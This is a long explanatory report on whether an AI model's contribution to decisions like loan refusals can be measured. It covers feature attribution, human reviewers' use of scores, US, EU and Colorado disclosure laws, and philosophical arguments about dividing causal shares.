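# Can the degree of an AI model's contribution to a decision be meaningfully quantified?

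## Two questions inside "how much did the AI contribute?"

Banks, employers and public agencies use AI models to help decide who gets a loan, a job or a benefit. A model uses information about a person to produce a score, a ranking or a recommendation. In some organisations that result settles the case, while in others a staff member considers it alongside other material before deciding. Someone who is refused may want to know how much the AI contributed, and a growing body of law requires organisations to give some account of this.

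"How much did the AI contribute?" can mean two things. One question is which pieces of information contributed to the model's result, and in what proportion. The other is how much the model's result contributed to the refusal, compared with the people and fixed rules that also contributed. The best-known tools for putting numbers on AI decisions answer only the first question, but people often read the results as if they answered the second too.

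### One loan application

A person applies to a bank for a loan. Three facts count against the application: a high debt ratio (D), meaning that debt payments take up a large part of the applicant's income; a missed payment on an earlier loan (M); and a short time in the current job (T). Each is an *input*, an item of information about a case that the model uses, and all three are ordinary choices. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a US bank regulator, lists past credit performance, current debt and time with the present employer among the common predictors in its manual for examiners of credit card lending (FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter whose text dates from 2007).

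The manual also describes how a traditional scorecard works. The developer collects past accounts, normally at least 1,000 that went well and 1,000 that went badly, along with about 750 rejected applications. The developer then uses statistical analysis to find the characteristics that separate good accounts from bad, and assigns points to each possible answer. To score a new applicant, the bank looks up the points for each answer and adds them. Anyone with the table can see how the missed payment affected the score by looking up its points, without a special method.

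Many machine-learning models have no such table. A missed payment may raise the estimated risk sharply for someone deep in debt and hardly at all for someone who owes nothing, so we can't assign M a single number in advance. This is much of the reason an input's contribution is hard to measure.

The model's *output* is what it produces for a case, here an estimate that the applicant has a 62% risk of default (failing to repay). The same model estimates a 10% risk for a reference case, an applicant without these three marks against them.

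To turn an estimate into a recommendation, the bank needs a *cut-off*, the value at which its answer changes from yes to no. This bank refuses at an estimated risk of 40% or above, so 62% becomes "refuse". The cut-off is not part of the model. According to the FDIC manual, a bank's management sets it by weighing the revenue from extra approvals against the extra losses. A bank willing to take more risk, with a cut-off of 65%, would lend to the same applicant on the same estimate. So even when no employee looks at the file, the refusal is partly due to the people who chose the cut-off.

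The *decision* is the final outcome for the applicant, and it may differ from the recommendation. Some banks have a person review applications whose scores fall within a set band. Staff can also override the cut-off in either direction, using information that the scoring system did not use. The FDIC warns examiners that a high volume of overrides amounts to having no cut-off. Fixed rules, such as automatic refusal after a bankruptcy, apply whatever the score.

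### Dividing up an output

A feature-attribution method ("feature" means an input) divides one output among the inputs. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe the result as a list of numbers, one for each input, that distributes credit or blame for a prediction. Each number is an *attribution*. Most additive methods divide the difference between the output for the case and the output for a reference. For the loan applicant, that difference is 62 − 10 = 52 percentage points, and a method that divides it completely returns three numbers, for D, M and T, that add up to 52. The difference is 52 only because someone chose a reference whose risk is 10%. Other common references are the population average and a sample of past cases, and each would generally give a different amount to divide.

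Attribution is narrower than explanation, which also covers similar past cases, general rules and statements of what would have to change. An attribution is also not normally a causal effect. If the applicant pays off half the debt, the bank balance and perhaps the credit record change along with D, and nobody can work out the model's new output from the attribution for D. Sarpong and Commey treat confusing attribution with causal effect as a major source of misreading where the stakes are high. They also hold that every method rests on assumptions, including some about the reference, and that readers need to know those assumptions to interpret the numbers.

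People also use the same terms for a whole population rather than a single case, to describe which inputs the model relies on across everyone it scores. *CredWise* (2026), a design for a credit-risk system, uses SHAP both to show what raised or lowered the output for one applicant and to examine the importance of inputs overall. SHAP is a popular attribution method based on the Shapley value from game theory.

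The two results can rank the same factors in opposite order. Suppose a bankruptcy adds 30 points to the estimated risk, but only one applicant in a hundred has one, while time at the present address moves everybody's estimate up or down by 2 points. The average effect across all applicants, ignoring the sign, is 2 points for the address and 0.3 for the bankruptcy. A chart of overall importance would put the address far ahead, which would mislead an applicant whose estimate rose mainly because of a bankruptcy. *Summarize with Caution* (2022) reports that developers commonly rely on such averages to get an overall sense of a model, and warns that reducing many attributions to one figure loses information.

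Some population-wide measures divide a different quantity from the one single-case measures divide. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) divides a model's predictive power among its inputs, based roughly on how much each input improves the predictions. An input can matter a great deal to accuracy across 100,000 loans and have no bearing on one refusal. A person who wants to know why they were refused needs the single-case figure, while a regulator who wants to know what a lender's model generally relies on needs the population-wide one.

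### A perfect breakdown and an unopened score

Suppose everyone accepts the reference and the method behind the loan applicant's attribution, and the three numbers add up to 52. How much did the model contribute to the refusal?

The three numbers don't measure how much the output contributed to the bank's decision. The bank may have refused automatically because 62% exceeds 40%, in which case an output of 10% would have led to approval. Or an underwriter, the employee who decides on applications, may have leaned towards approval, seen the 62% and changed her mind. Or she may never have opened the score and refused because she could not verify the applicant's income, in which case the output contributed nothing. The attribution is the same in all three cases.

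The point is easy to put formally. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) models a person who decides with the help of a prediction. In slightly simplified notation:

- output: ŷ = f(x), where x stands for the inputs and f for the model;
- decision: a = h(x, w, ŷ), where w is whatever the person knows and the model lacks, and h is the person's way of deciding;
- explanation: z = E(ŷ, x).

The function h does not appear in the last line, so z would be the same whether the underwriter followed every recommendation or ignored them all. This holds for any method of the form E, so even a better attribution method could not show what the output contributed. That requires information about h, which describes what the underwriter would have done with a different output or with none.

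Knowing how much the output influenced a decision also doesn't explain what produced the output. A bank might establish that its staff follow the model in every case, so that the output fully determines the decision, and still not know whether D or M produced the 62%.

An input can also affect the decision without passing through the model. Suppose the bank has a fixed rule against lending to anyone who missed a payment in the past year. M then leads to a refusal even if the model gives M no weight. M can also influence an underwriter who reads the credit file herself. So an attribution for M measures its effect on the model's output, and its effect on the decision may be larger or smaller. US credit rules already reflect this in one respect. According to the official commentary published by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, a lender that uses both a score and human judgement must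 take the reasons it gives from the part of the process that the applicant failed.

American mortgages offer unusually good figures on how often a software's output and the final decision differ, because lenders must report both. Most applications go through underwriting software from one of the government-backed mortgage programmes, which gives the lender a non-binding recommendation. An underwriter then decides, using the recommendation, any stricter standards the lender sets (called overlays) and a check of the applicant's documents. The underwriter can reject a loan that the software recommended because the house turns out to be worth less than expected, or approve one it did not recommend because the applicant has a good explanation for an old credit problem.

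In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) examined nearly 9 million such applications from 2018 and 2019. The software withheld a favourable recommendation from 6% of them, lenders refused 10%, and the two disagreed on 9%. These rounded figures imply that lenders refused about 6.5% of all applications despite a favourable recommendation and approved about 2.5% without one. The software had therefore recommended approval in roughly two-thirds of the refused applications. In those cases, even a flawless attribution of the software's output would not explain the refusal, because the software had recommended approval.

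The lender and the software agreed in the other 91% of cases, but that figure doesn't measure the software's influence. Both approve nearly everyone, and two parties deciding independently at these rates would agree about 85% of the time by chance. Underwriters and software also look at much of the same information, so they would often reach the same answer even if no underwriter ever saw a recommendation. Bhutta and colleagues leave the recommendation out of their equation for the lender's decision, for simplicity, reasoning that it is itself a function of applicant information already in the equation. That is a sensible shortcut for a study of discrimination, but measuring the system's contribution requires estimating how the recommendation affects the lender's decision, which can't be done from records of agreement alone.

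### Contribution and blame

Neither kind of contribution settles who is at fault. Contribution and fault are easy to confuse because "responsibility" in everyday speech covers both having caused something and having to answer for it, and some technical work uses the word for a purely causal quantity.

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, distinguish causation, responsibility and blame using the case of a doctor whose treatment kills a patient. The treatment caused the death, and the doctor may have a degree of responsibility of 1, the maximum in their technical sense. The doctor's blame depends on what the doctor knew, or, as legal arguments often put it, should have known, about the drug's danger to people with high blood pressure. They add that their definitions deliberately leave out the agent's intentions and available alternatives, both of which a moral judgement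 would seem to need.

The same is true of the loan. Suppose the missed payment belongs to a stranger with the same name and got into the applicant's file by mistake. M still contributes just as much to the 62%, and if the bank refuses automatically, the 62% still contributes just as much to the refusal. The mistake changes only the case against whoever mixed up the files or failed to check them. Mortgage lenders can deal with such errors without changing the model. Under Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide*, the rulebook of a large government-backed buyer of home loans, a lender may consider underwriting a loan by hand when serious errors in a credit report have spoiled the software's recommendation.

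### Can either contribution have a number?

The remaining questions are whether the contribution of an input, or of the system, has a measurable size, and what must be specified beforehand for the measurement to mean something. The laws come first because they determine what organisations have to account for and to whom. An older problem about causes underlies the laws: when several factors produce an outcome together, it is not obvious that each has a share.

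The report then discusses the contribution of an input, which takes the most space. It begins with the Shapley value, a rule for dividing a total among those who produced it, and explains what its mathematics does and does not guarantee. It then covers four problems with the numbers: they depend on the choice of reference, inputs can be correlated, a large attribution does not mean that changing the input would have changed the decision, and an interested party can influence the result. Experiments can test how well attributions match what models do. Language models, which work from whole texts instead of a few fields on a form, raise further difficulties.

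The system's contribution comes next because measuring it requires evidence about people as well as models. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), one attempt to quantify it, uses information theory to compute the human's causal share in a joint decision, on the assumption that the characteristics of both the human and the machine are fully known.

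## What the laws require organisations to state

Some laws on automated decisions require an organisation to state the degree to which a system contributed to a decision, some to describe the role the system played, and some to give reasons for the outcome. Many also set a threshold of influence that the system must reach before any duty applies. Degree, role and threshold all concern the system's contribution, while reasons mostly concern the inputs.

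### Colorado's "degree", and the "role" that replaced it

Colorado came closest to requiring a measurement. Its Senate Bill 24-205, passed in 2024, covered AI systems that were a substantial factor in decisions about loans, jobs, housing and similar matters. An organisation that turned someone down with the help of such a system would have had to disclose its principal reasons, including "the degree to which, and manner in which," the system contributed. The act did not define "degree" or name a method, unit or scale, so a bank could have written "60%" or "substantially" and there would have been no way to tell from the text whether either answer was right.

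The original act never took effect. The Colorado General Assembly postponed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. Under the new act, an organisation has 30 days after an adverse outcome to send the person a plain-language description of the decision and "the role the covered ADMT played" in it. ADMT stands for automated decision-making technology, meaning software that processes personal data to produce an output for use in a decision about someone. The new duty omits the original act's terms "degree" and "principal reasons". The state's attorney general may write standards for describing the role.

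An AI system's role in a decision is easier to describe than the degree of its contribution, but the applicant learns less from the description. The statement "The system produced a score, which an underwriter considered" is true whether the underwriter changed her mind on seeing the 62% or glanced at it and refused for her own reasons.

The attorney general's office published draft rules in August 2026. Rule 6.4 of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* would require the notice to describe the organisation's purpose in using the system and the roles of the system, any human reviewers and any other systems. In one of the rule's examples, an employer tells an unsuccessful job candidate that an automated system produced a score, which is "equally weighted along with the scores created by company employees"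 who interviewed the candidate.

This is a poor measure of the system's contribution. If three employees held interviews, the example is consistent with the system's score making up either half of the total (one score against the interviewers' combined score) or a quarter of it (one score among four).

Even when the weights are clear, two equally weighted scores can contribute unequally to a decision. Suppose the employer averages the system's score with a single score from the interviewers and rejects anyone below 60. One candidate gets 30 from the system and 80 from the interviewers, and another gets the reverse. Both average 55, so the employer rejects both and sends them the same notice, although the first was rejected because of the system's low score and the second because of the interviewers'. Weights can also mislead across a whole pool of candidates. If the interviewers give nearly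 everyone about 70 while the system's scores run from 20 to 95, the final ranking will follow the system's scores almost entirely, despite their 50% weight.

The draft's other examples contain no weights. In one, a landlord explains that an employee reviews the system's score before setting a security deposit. Sample notices in Rule 6.5 describe the system as the "sole basis" for a decision, or add that one human reviewer verified the outcome or that two looked at it. A tenant who reads that an employee reviewed the score can't tell how often, if ever, employees change the scores.

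The draft went further than the act by covering the inputs. The Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose*, which accompanied the draft, lists the system's role and the principal reasons for the outcome as separate items that an organisation must disclose. The reasons must be specific, such as "credit score and length of employment" rather than "internal policies". If one of the reasons is a score, the notice must include it, as in the draft's example of a tenant whose predicted risk of damaging the property is 82 out of 100. That score is the system's output, and the draft did not require the organisation to state how much it raised the deposit.

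Under the same draft rule, an organisation breaches the act if it cannot explain how the system materially influenced the decision or used the person's data. Developers, the companies that supply such systems, should give their customers instructions for working out the primary factors behind a particular output. Later drafts revised and renumbered these rules, so the August examples are evidence of how the office first understood "role" but may not reflect the final wording.

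The loan applicant from the previous section might never receive a description of the system's role. Federal law already requires lenders to send a notice of reasons after a refusal. Under the act, that notice is enough only if it also meets the act's disclosure requirements. Draft Rule 6.7 was less strict. The federal notice would be enough if it arrived within 30 days and explained the applicant's rights and how to get more information about the system. It would not have to describe the system's role. A bank following the August draft could have told the applicant about D and M without saying whether a person or a cut-off made the decision.

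One provision of the act could produce percentages. When someone sues over unlawful discrimination in a decision that a system materially influenced, the court must divide fault between the developer and the *deployer* (the organisation that used the system) according to their "relative fault for the violation". The developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, marketed or contracted for. Colorado juries already assign percentages of fault in ordinary injury cases, so a finding of 70% for the employer and 30% for the software company is plausible. But those percentages would divide fault between two companies, and the employer's 70% would cover everything it did wrong, from choosing an unsuitable system to failing to train the staff who read the system's scores. As with Chockler and Halpern's doctor, a party's knowledge can change its share of the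 fault without changing what the software contributed.

### The EU's right to an explanation of the role

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, also uses the word "role". Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in a decision, and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a "high-risk" system listed in the act's Annex III, such as those for credit scoring, recruitment and access to public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already give the person the same right. The act doesn't define "role" or "main elements".

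It is unclear when the right to an explanation under Article 86 takes effect. Most of the act, including Article 86, was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 then postponed the rules on Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The postponement covers the provisions that classify systems as high-risk and set requirements for them, but Article 86 is in a different chapter. On a literal reading, people have had the right since August 2026. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the provision that makes an Annex III system high-risk does not apply yet. A bank would have a good argument that it owes no Article 86 explanation before December 2027, so someone refused a loan today would do better to rely on the EU's data protection law.

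### Reasons for a refusal

Under Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, a person subject to an automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual result.

The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed the question in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data to reach that result. A copy of the algorithm or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible.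 If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

The Court also suggested that it might be enough to state the extent to which a change in the person's data would have led to a different result. Such an explanation can contain numbers. For example, a lender might tell an applicant that the result would have been favourable with €3,000 less debt. But this figure describes what would have happened with different data, not how much each input contributed to the actual output.

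American credit law has required reasons for much longer. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and the regulation that implements it, Regulation B, require a lender to give the specific "principal reason(s)" for a refusal. Regulation B expressly bars a lender from simply telling the applicant that they failed to achieve a qualifying score. In an automatic refusal, "we refused you because the model's estimate was 62% and our limit is 40%" accurately describes what the system contributed, but it does not satisfy the regulation because the lender has to name the inputs behind the score.

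According to the official commentary on the regulation, the lender may give as reasons only factors that it actually scored or considered, and it may not leave out a principal reason. Giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and it has some choice in how it selects the reasons, including which group of applicants it uses for comparison.

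None of this requires the notice to include a number, but the lender still has to rank the contributions of D, M and T to know which are principal. For a model with no table of points, the ranking usually comes from an attribution method.

The lender must also know something about how the system contributed to the decision. When a person decides by judgement, the commentary requires the reasons to come from the parts of the applicant's record that the person reviewed. For the underwriter who never opened the score, the correct reason is the unverified income. A bank that automatically printed the three largest attributions on its notice would give the applicant three wrong reasons.

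Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), another federal law, a lender that refuses someone partly because of a credit score based on a credit agency's report must disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it, normally up to four, ranked by their effect on the score. This is the closest any of these laws in force comes to requiring a measurement of contribution. The FCRA doesn't specify how to measure these effects, so two defensible methods could rank the same applicant's factors differently.

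The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, issued two circulars applying these duties to complex algorithms. In 2022 it said that a lender cannot excuse vague or inaccurate reasons by citing its model's complexity. In 2023 it added that a lender may not pick the nearest item from the regulation's sample checklist if that item isn't the real reason. The Bureau has since retreated from much of its earlier guidance, withdrawing 67 documents in May 2025. The current weight of the two circulars matters little, because they only interpret a duty set by Regulation B, which has no exception for models that are hard to explain.

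### How much influence brings a law into play

The right to information about an automated decision's logic is of little use if the organisation can reply that a human made the decision. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", and SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, relied on that wording to argue that it produced scores while the banks made the decisions.

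In December 2023 the Court of Justice rejected the argument (*SCHUFA Holding*, C-634/21). It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender that receives it "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to grant a contract. The Court did not put a figure on "strongly". The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases, which is evidently enough, but the judgment does not establish whether 70% would be. The refusal rate is also imperfect evidence of how strongly a lender draws on a score. As the mortgage figures in the previous section showed, a lender and a piece of software can agree very often because they use the same facts.

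Under the judgment, a person must in practice show that the score contributed enough to the lender's decision before Article 15(1)(h) guarantees them an account of how their data produced the score.

California's threshold depends on the human's part in the process. Its regulations under the California Consumer Privacy Act apply to automated decisions from 1 January 2027, and cover technology that replaces human decision-making or "substantially replaces" it. As Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains, a business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. A human counts as involved only if they:

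- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

This test does not measure influence. A reviewer who met all three conditions would keep the system outside the regulations even if they agreed with it 10,000 times in a row. The advantage is that a business can check each condition without working out what the reviewer would have done with a different score.

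Where the regulations do apply, they cover both contributions. Before using the system, the business must describe which categories of personal information affect the output, whether the output is the sole factor or one of several, and the human's role. On request, it must also disclose the output, how the system processed the person's information to produce it, and how the business used it. The business can give all of this in words, except an output that is a score. The regulations also exclude many smaller organisations, because they apply only to businesses that pass one of the privacy act's size or data-trading thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million.

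Colorado's threshold is the most ambitious of the three. The 2026 act applies to a system only if an organisation uses it to "materially influence" a decision. This means the output must be "a non-de minimis factor" (one not too trivial to count) in making the decision and must affect the outcome. The 2024 act had a lower bar. According to Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*, which covers the proposal that introduced the new phrase, a system was a "substantial factor" under the old act if it merely assisted in the decision and could alter it.

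The 2026 act replaces possible influence with actual influence as the test. Suppose an underwriter consults the 62% but would have refused at any figure. The score assisted her and could have altered the decision, so the 2024 act would probably have covered it. It is doubtful whether the score "affects the outcome" under the 2026 act. However, the new definition makes the distinction less clear by listing scoring, ranking and recommending among the ways an output can affect an outcome, so a consumer's lawyer could argue that any score the underwriter used is enough.

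### Two versions of "materially influence"

The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two standards for applying the definition and invited comments on which to adopt. Under both, the rules would presume that a score, ranking, recommendation or similar output had materially influenced the decision if the output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it (or the organisation used it to screen what the decision-maker saw), and the decision was consistent with it. The organisation could rebut the presumption with evidence. The two standards differ in what makes an output too minor to count and in what evidence is enough to rebut the presumption.

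| | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| An output is too minor to count if | it had only a trifling, trivial or incidental impact on the outcome | it was not a substantial factor in the decision |
| If other factors mattered more | that alone does not make the output minor | the output may be minor, if independent factors played a significantly larger role |
| Points to consider | whether the decision-maker reviewed the output before deciding, reached a decision consistent with it, saw the primary evidence, and judged independently | whether the decision-maker analysed other information, whether the output played a significantly smaller role than that information, whether that information fits the outcome, and whether the decision-maker had the expertise and authority to decide on it |
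| Evidence that can rebut the presumption | the decision-maker recorded a judgement before the output was available, never viewed the output, decided against it, or applied a documented deciding factor such as a minimum grade average; or other persuasive evidence of independent judgement | the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information that was consistent with the outcome, and had the authority and knowledge to decide on it |

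Byte Back (2026), a legal blog on data privacy, concluded that the standards differ mainly in how hard the presumption is to rebut, and that organisations would find it easier to escape the act under Standard 2.

The loan application shows why. Suppose the underwriter sees the 62%, spends half an hour on the file, finds the high debt and the missed payment, and refuses. Under Standard 1, the bank would struggle to make its case because she saw the score first, recorded no view beforehand and reached the answer it suggested. It doesn't help the bank that the file mattered more to her than the score. Under Standard 2, the bank would probably succeed because it can show that she reviewed substantial information, that the information supports a refusal, and that she had the authority and experience to decide.

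But suppose also that, without the score, she would have read the same file and approved the loan. The bank's evidence under Standard 2 would be the same, because it covers only what else she had in front of her and whether she was competent to use it. Standard 1 allows for much better evidence of what she would have done without the score, namely a judgement recorded before the output became available. If she had written "approve" and then changed it to "refuse" after seeing the 62%, the bank would have a record of the score's influence.

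Standard 2 also requires a comparison of sizes, which Standard 1 mostly avoids. To decide whether the output played a "significantly smaller role" than the other information, someone has to treat both roles as quantities, or at least rank them. The proposal gave no unit or method for comparing them.

The office chose Standard 2 in an interim draft of 6 October 2026. The draft also accepted consistently applied cut-offs as rebuttal evidence, an idea from Standard 1, and allowed other evidence from the time of the decision. In its letter *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce welcomed the choice of Standard 2 but disputed the presumption that remained.

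The attorney general adopted rules on 19 November. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter article for recruiters, quotes the main provisions. Under the adopted Rule 6.2, the presumption applies to a score, ranking or recommendation about a person that the deployer reviewed "before or during the decision-making process". The conditions Staney quotes do not require the decision to match the output, but an employer can use a decision that went against the output as evidence in rebuttal. The list of such evidence also includes an independent review of substantial other information, the authority and expertise to carry it out, and the time reasonably necessary to do so. The time requirement is missing from both August standards.

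In one example from the adopted rules, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but evidence of the rest of the review would probably rebut it. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else has no such evidence.

Staney reports that the rules were adopted but not yet final as of 3 December. The act still takes effect on 1 January 2027, but a court order suspends its enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules in a case brought by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that xAI sued in April 2026 to challenge the 2024 act. Only the attorney general can enforce the new act, so a rejected applicant cannot use it to sue a bank for leaving out the system's role.

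### Whether any law demands a number

None of these laws, whether in force or about to apply, requires an organisation to quantify how much an input contributed to an output or how much a system contributed to a decision. Several do require judgements that depend on relative size, such as which reasons are "principal", whether a lender draws "strongly" on a score, and whether an output's role was "significantly smaller" than that of other information. Organisations therefore have a reason to measure contribution, though they don't have to publish the result and are largely free to choose the method.

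| Law | What the organisation must state, or what brings the law into play | Contribution concerned | Status in early December 2026 | Does it demand a number for contribution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2024 act | The degree and manner of the system's contribution, as part of the principal reasons | System, and inputs through the reasons | Replaced before it took effect | Possibly; "degree" had no definition |
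| Colorado's 2026 act | The system's role, if the output materially influenced the decision; the draft rules added principal reasons | System, and inputs through the rules | Applies from 1 January 2027; enforcement suspended | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | System | Start date open to argument: August 2026 or December 2027 | No |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Meaningful information about the logic involved | Inputs | In force | No |
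| GDPR, Article 22, after *SCHUFA* | Applies to a score if the lender draws strongly on it | System | In force | No |
| ECOA and Regulation B | Specific principal reasons for the refusal | Inputs | In force | No, but the lender must select the main reasons |
| FCRA | The credit score and the key factors that lowered it, in order | Inputs | In force | No; a number for the output and a ranking of the inputs |
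| California's regulations | How the system produced the output and how the business used it, if the system replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Both | Apply from 1 January 2027 | No |

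## When a cause has a measurable share in an outcome

Suppose a bank went further than any of these laws require and told a rejected applicant that its AI contributed 40% to the refusal. We need to know what would make that claim true before choosing a method to calculate the figure.

According to *Cause and Context* (Kaiserman, 2016), a philosophy thesis on causation and the law, people mean at least three things when they call one event more of a cause than another. They may mean that it caused a larger part of the outcome. If one company breaks a contract worth £100 and another breaks one worth £400, the second caused 80% of the £500 loss. They may mean that it made a larger difference. If the First World War would have been shorter without rigid mobilisation timetables, but would not have happened at all without imperialism, imperialism made the larger difference. Or they may mean that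 it contributed more to a single effect that has no parts. If a motion passes with the support of one committee member who has two votes and another who has one, the first contributed more to its passing.

A loan refusal has no parts, so removing the AI can't make it 40% smaller. Removing the AI could make a refusal 40% less likely, which is a sensible claim but needs evidence, such as a trial. Otherwise, the 40% must be either a share of something else, such as a points total, or a share in Kaiserman's committee sense, and philosophers disagree about whether shares of that kind exist.

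### An AI and a reviewer

A *but-for cause* is a factor without which the outcome would not have occurred. We start with it because it requires no theory of shares. For example, three banks might each use an AI and a human reviewer to assess loan files.

The first bank refuses a loan only if both the AI and the reviewer flag the file, and here both do. If either had not flagged it, the bank would have approved the loan. Each flag is therefore a but-for cause of the whole refusal. If we read the but-for test as a measure of contribution, each flag contributes 100%, and the total is 200%.

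At the second bank, either flag is enough for a refusal, and again both the AI and the reviewer flag the file. Without either one of the flags, the bank would still have refused because of the other. Neither flag is therefore a but-for cause, and the contributions add up to 0%, even though something plainly caused the refusal.

The third bank adds up risk points. The AI gives the applicant 20 points and the reviewer gives 30, for a total of 50. Removing the AI's points would lower the total by 20, and removing the reviewer's would lower it by 30, so the two effects add up to the total. Each effect is the same size however many points the other party gives. If zero points counts as no contribution, the AI contributed 40% of the total, and no further rule is needed to divide it.

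But an applicant cares about the decision, and to reach one the bank must compare the total with a cut-off. Here is what happens to the same 20 and 30 points under three different cut-offs:

| Bank refuses at | Without the AI's 20 points | Without the reviewer's 30 points | But-for cause of the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 points or more | 30 points, approved | 20 points, approved | Both |
| 25 points or more | 30 points, refused | 20 points, approved | The reviewer only |
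| 15 points or more | 30 points, refused | 20 points, refused | Neither |

With a cut-off of 40, the third bank is equivalent to the first, and with a cut-off of 15 it is equivalent to the second. The AI supplied 40% of the total points in every row, but that doesn't mean it contributed 40% of the refusal.

### Why interacting causes have no unique share

The classic explanation of this pattern comes from a dispute over genes and environment. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006; first published in 1974) compares two building jobs. If two men lay bricks, we can measure each man's contribution to the wall by counting his bricks. If one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. Lewontin thinks it even more absurd to divide a man's height into inches from his genes and inches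 from his environment.

Sober (2010) begins *Apportioning causal responsibility*, a 1988 essay, by asking whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. This question has an answer because Newton's law gives the gravitational force and Coulomb's law gives the electrical force. The two forces add, so each has a definite size of its own, like the bricks.

Applied to decisions, the argument runs as follows:

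1. A cause has a factual share in an outcome only if the effects are separable, meaning that each cause adds the same amount whatever the other causes are doing.
2. Causes that interact are not separable, because what one adds depends on the others.
3. Decisions with cut-offs contain interactions.
4. So the causes of such a decision have no unique shares in it.

In symbols, an outcome f that depends on the AI's output a and the reviewer's judgement r is separable if f(a, r) = g(a) + h(r). The third bank's points total has this form.

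The second premise is close to a definition. The third is true of any yes-or-no decision that both parties can sometimes change, with or without a cut-off. An approval can be counted as 0 and a refusal as 1. If each party's flag added the same amount whatever the other party did, that amount would have to be 1, because each flag sometimes turns an approval into a refusal. The two flags together would then add 2, but the outcome cannot exceed 1. The exception is a decision that only one party can ever change, and that party's share is trivially 100%.

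A popular way round the problem is to ask how much of the variation in refusals across all applicants goes with variation in the AI's flags, rather than what produced this refusal. Analysis of variance does this, and the resulting percentages look like shares. Lewontin objected that they depend on the population as well as on how the causes work. Suppose that at the first bank, where a refusal requires flags from both the AI and the reviewer, the AI flags half of all files and the reviewer independently flags 95%. The AI's flags then account for about 90% of the variation in refusals, the reviewer's for about 5%, and the interaction for the other 5%. If the two flagging rates were swapped, the AI's and the reviewer's shares would swap too, although the bank would apply the same rule and still refuse any file that both had flagged.

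Such shares are also a poor guide to the effect of an intervention. Lewontin points out that even if a trait is 100% heritable in a population, a simple change in the environment could alter it completely. Likewise, if the reviewer flagged every file, the AI's flags would account for all the variation in refusals and the reviewer's for none. But refusals would end if the reviewer stopped flagging files.

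Anyone who wants to keep percentages for single decisions has to reject the first premise, most naturally by arguing that a total can have principled shares even when the effects aren't separable. We might require that the shares add up to the whole and that interchangeable causes get equal shares. Under these rules, the AI's share at the first bank is 50%, because the two flags are interchangeable. The Shapley value extends this kind of reasoning to causes that are not interchangeable.

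The same two requirements also give 50% at the second bank, even though withdrawing the AI's flag would have got the applicant a loan at the first bank and changed nothing at the second. An applicant who hears "50%" can't tell which bank they are dealing with. Nobody could discover, by examining either bank's files or rerunning its system, that the true figure was 60%. The 50% seems to be an allocation, like flatmates' agreement on how to split the rent. Such an agreement can be fair, and consistent with how they split other bills, but it doesn't measure anything that existed before they agreed on it. This leaves open whether some allocations are better than others.

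### Degrees of causation

Several authors have tried to measure how much a cause contributes to an outcome. Chockler and Halpern define a cause's *degree of responsibility* as 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before changing that cause alone would change the outcome. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters must switch sides before any single vote becomes decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1.

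At the first bank, each flag is already decisive and has a degree of 1. At the second, the AI's flag becomes decisive once we remove the reviewer's, so k is 1 and each flag has a degree of 1/2. The degrees distinguish the two banks, but they aren't shares, since those of the six voters in the close election add up to 6. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

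The measure also doesn't account for the size of each contribution. In one of their examples, one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch that can hold 999, another dumps 100, and the porch collapses. They put both degrees at 1/2, though by their own definition both should be 1, because the porch would have stood if either load had been missing. Either way, both people get the same degree, even though one dumped nine times as much as the other.

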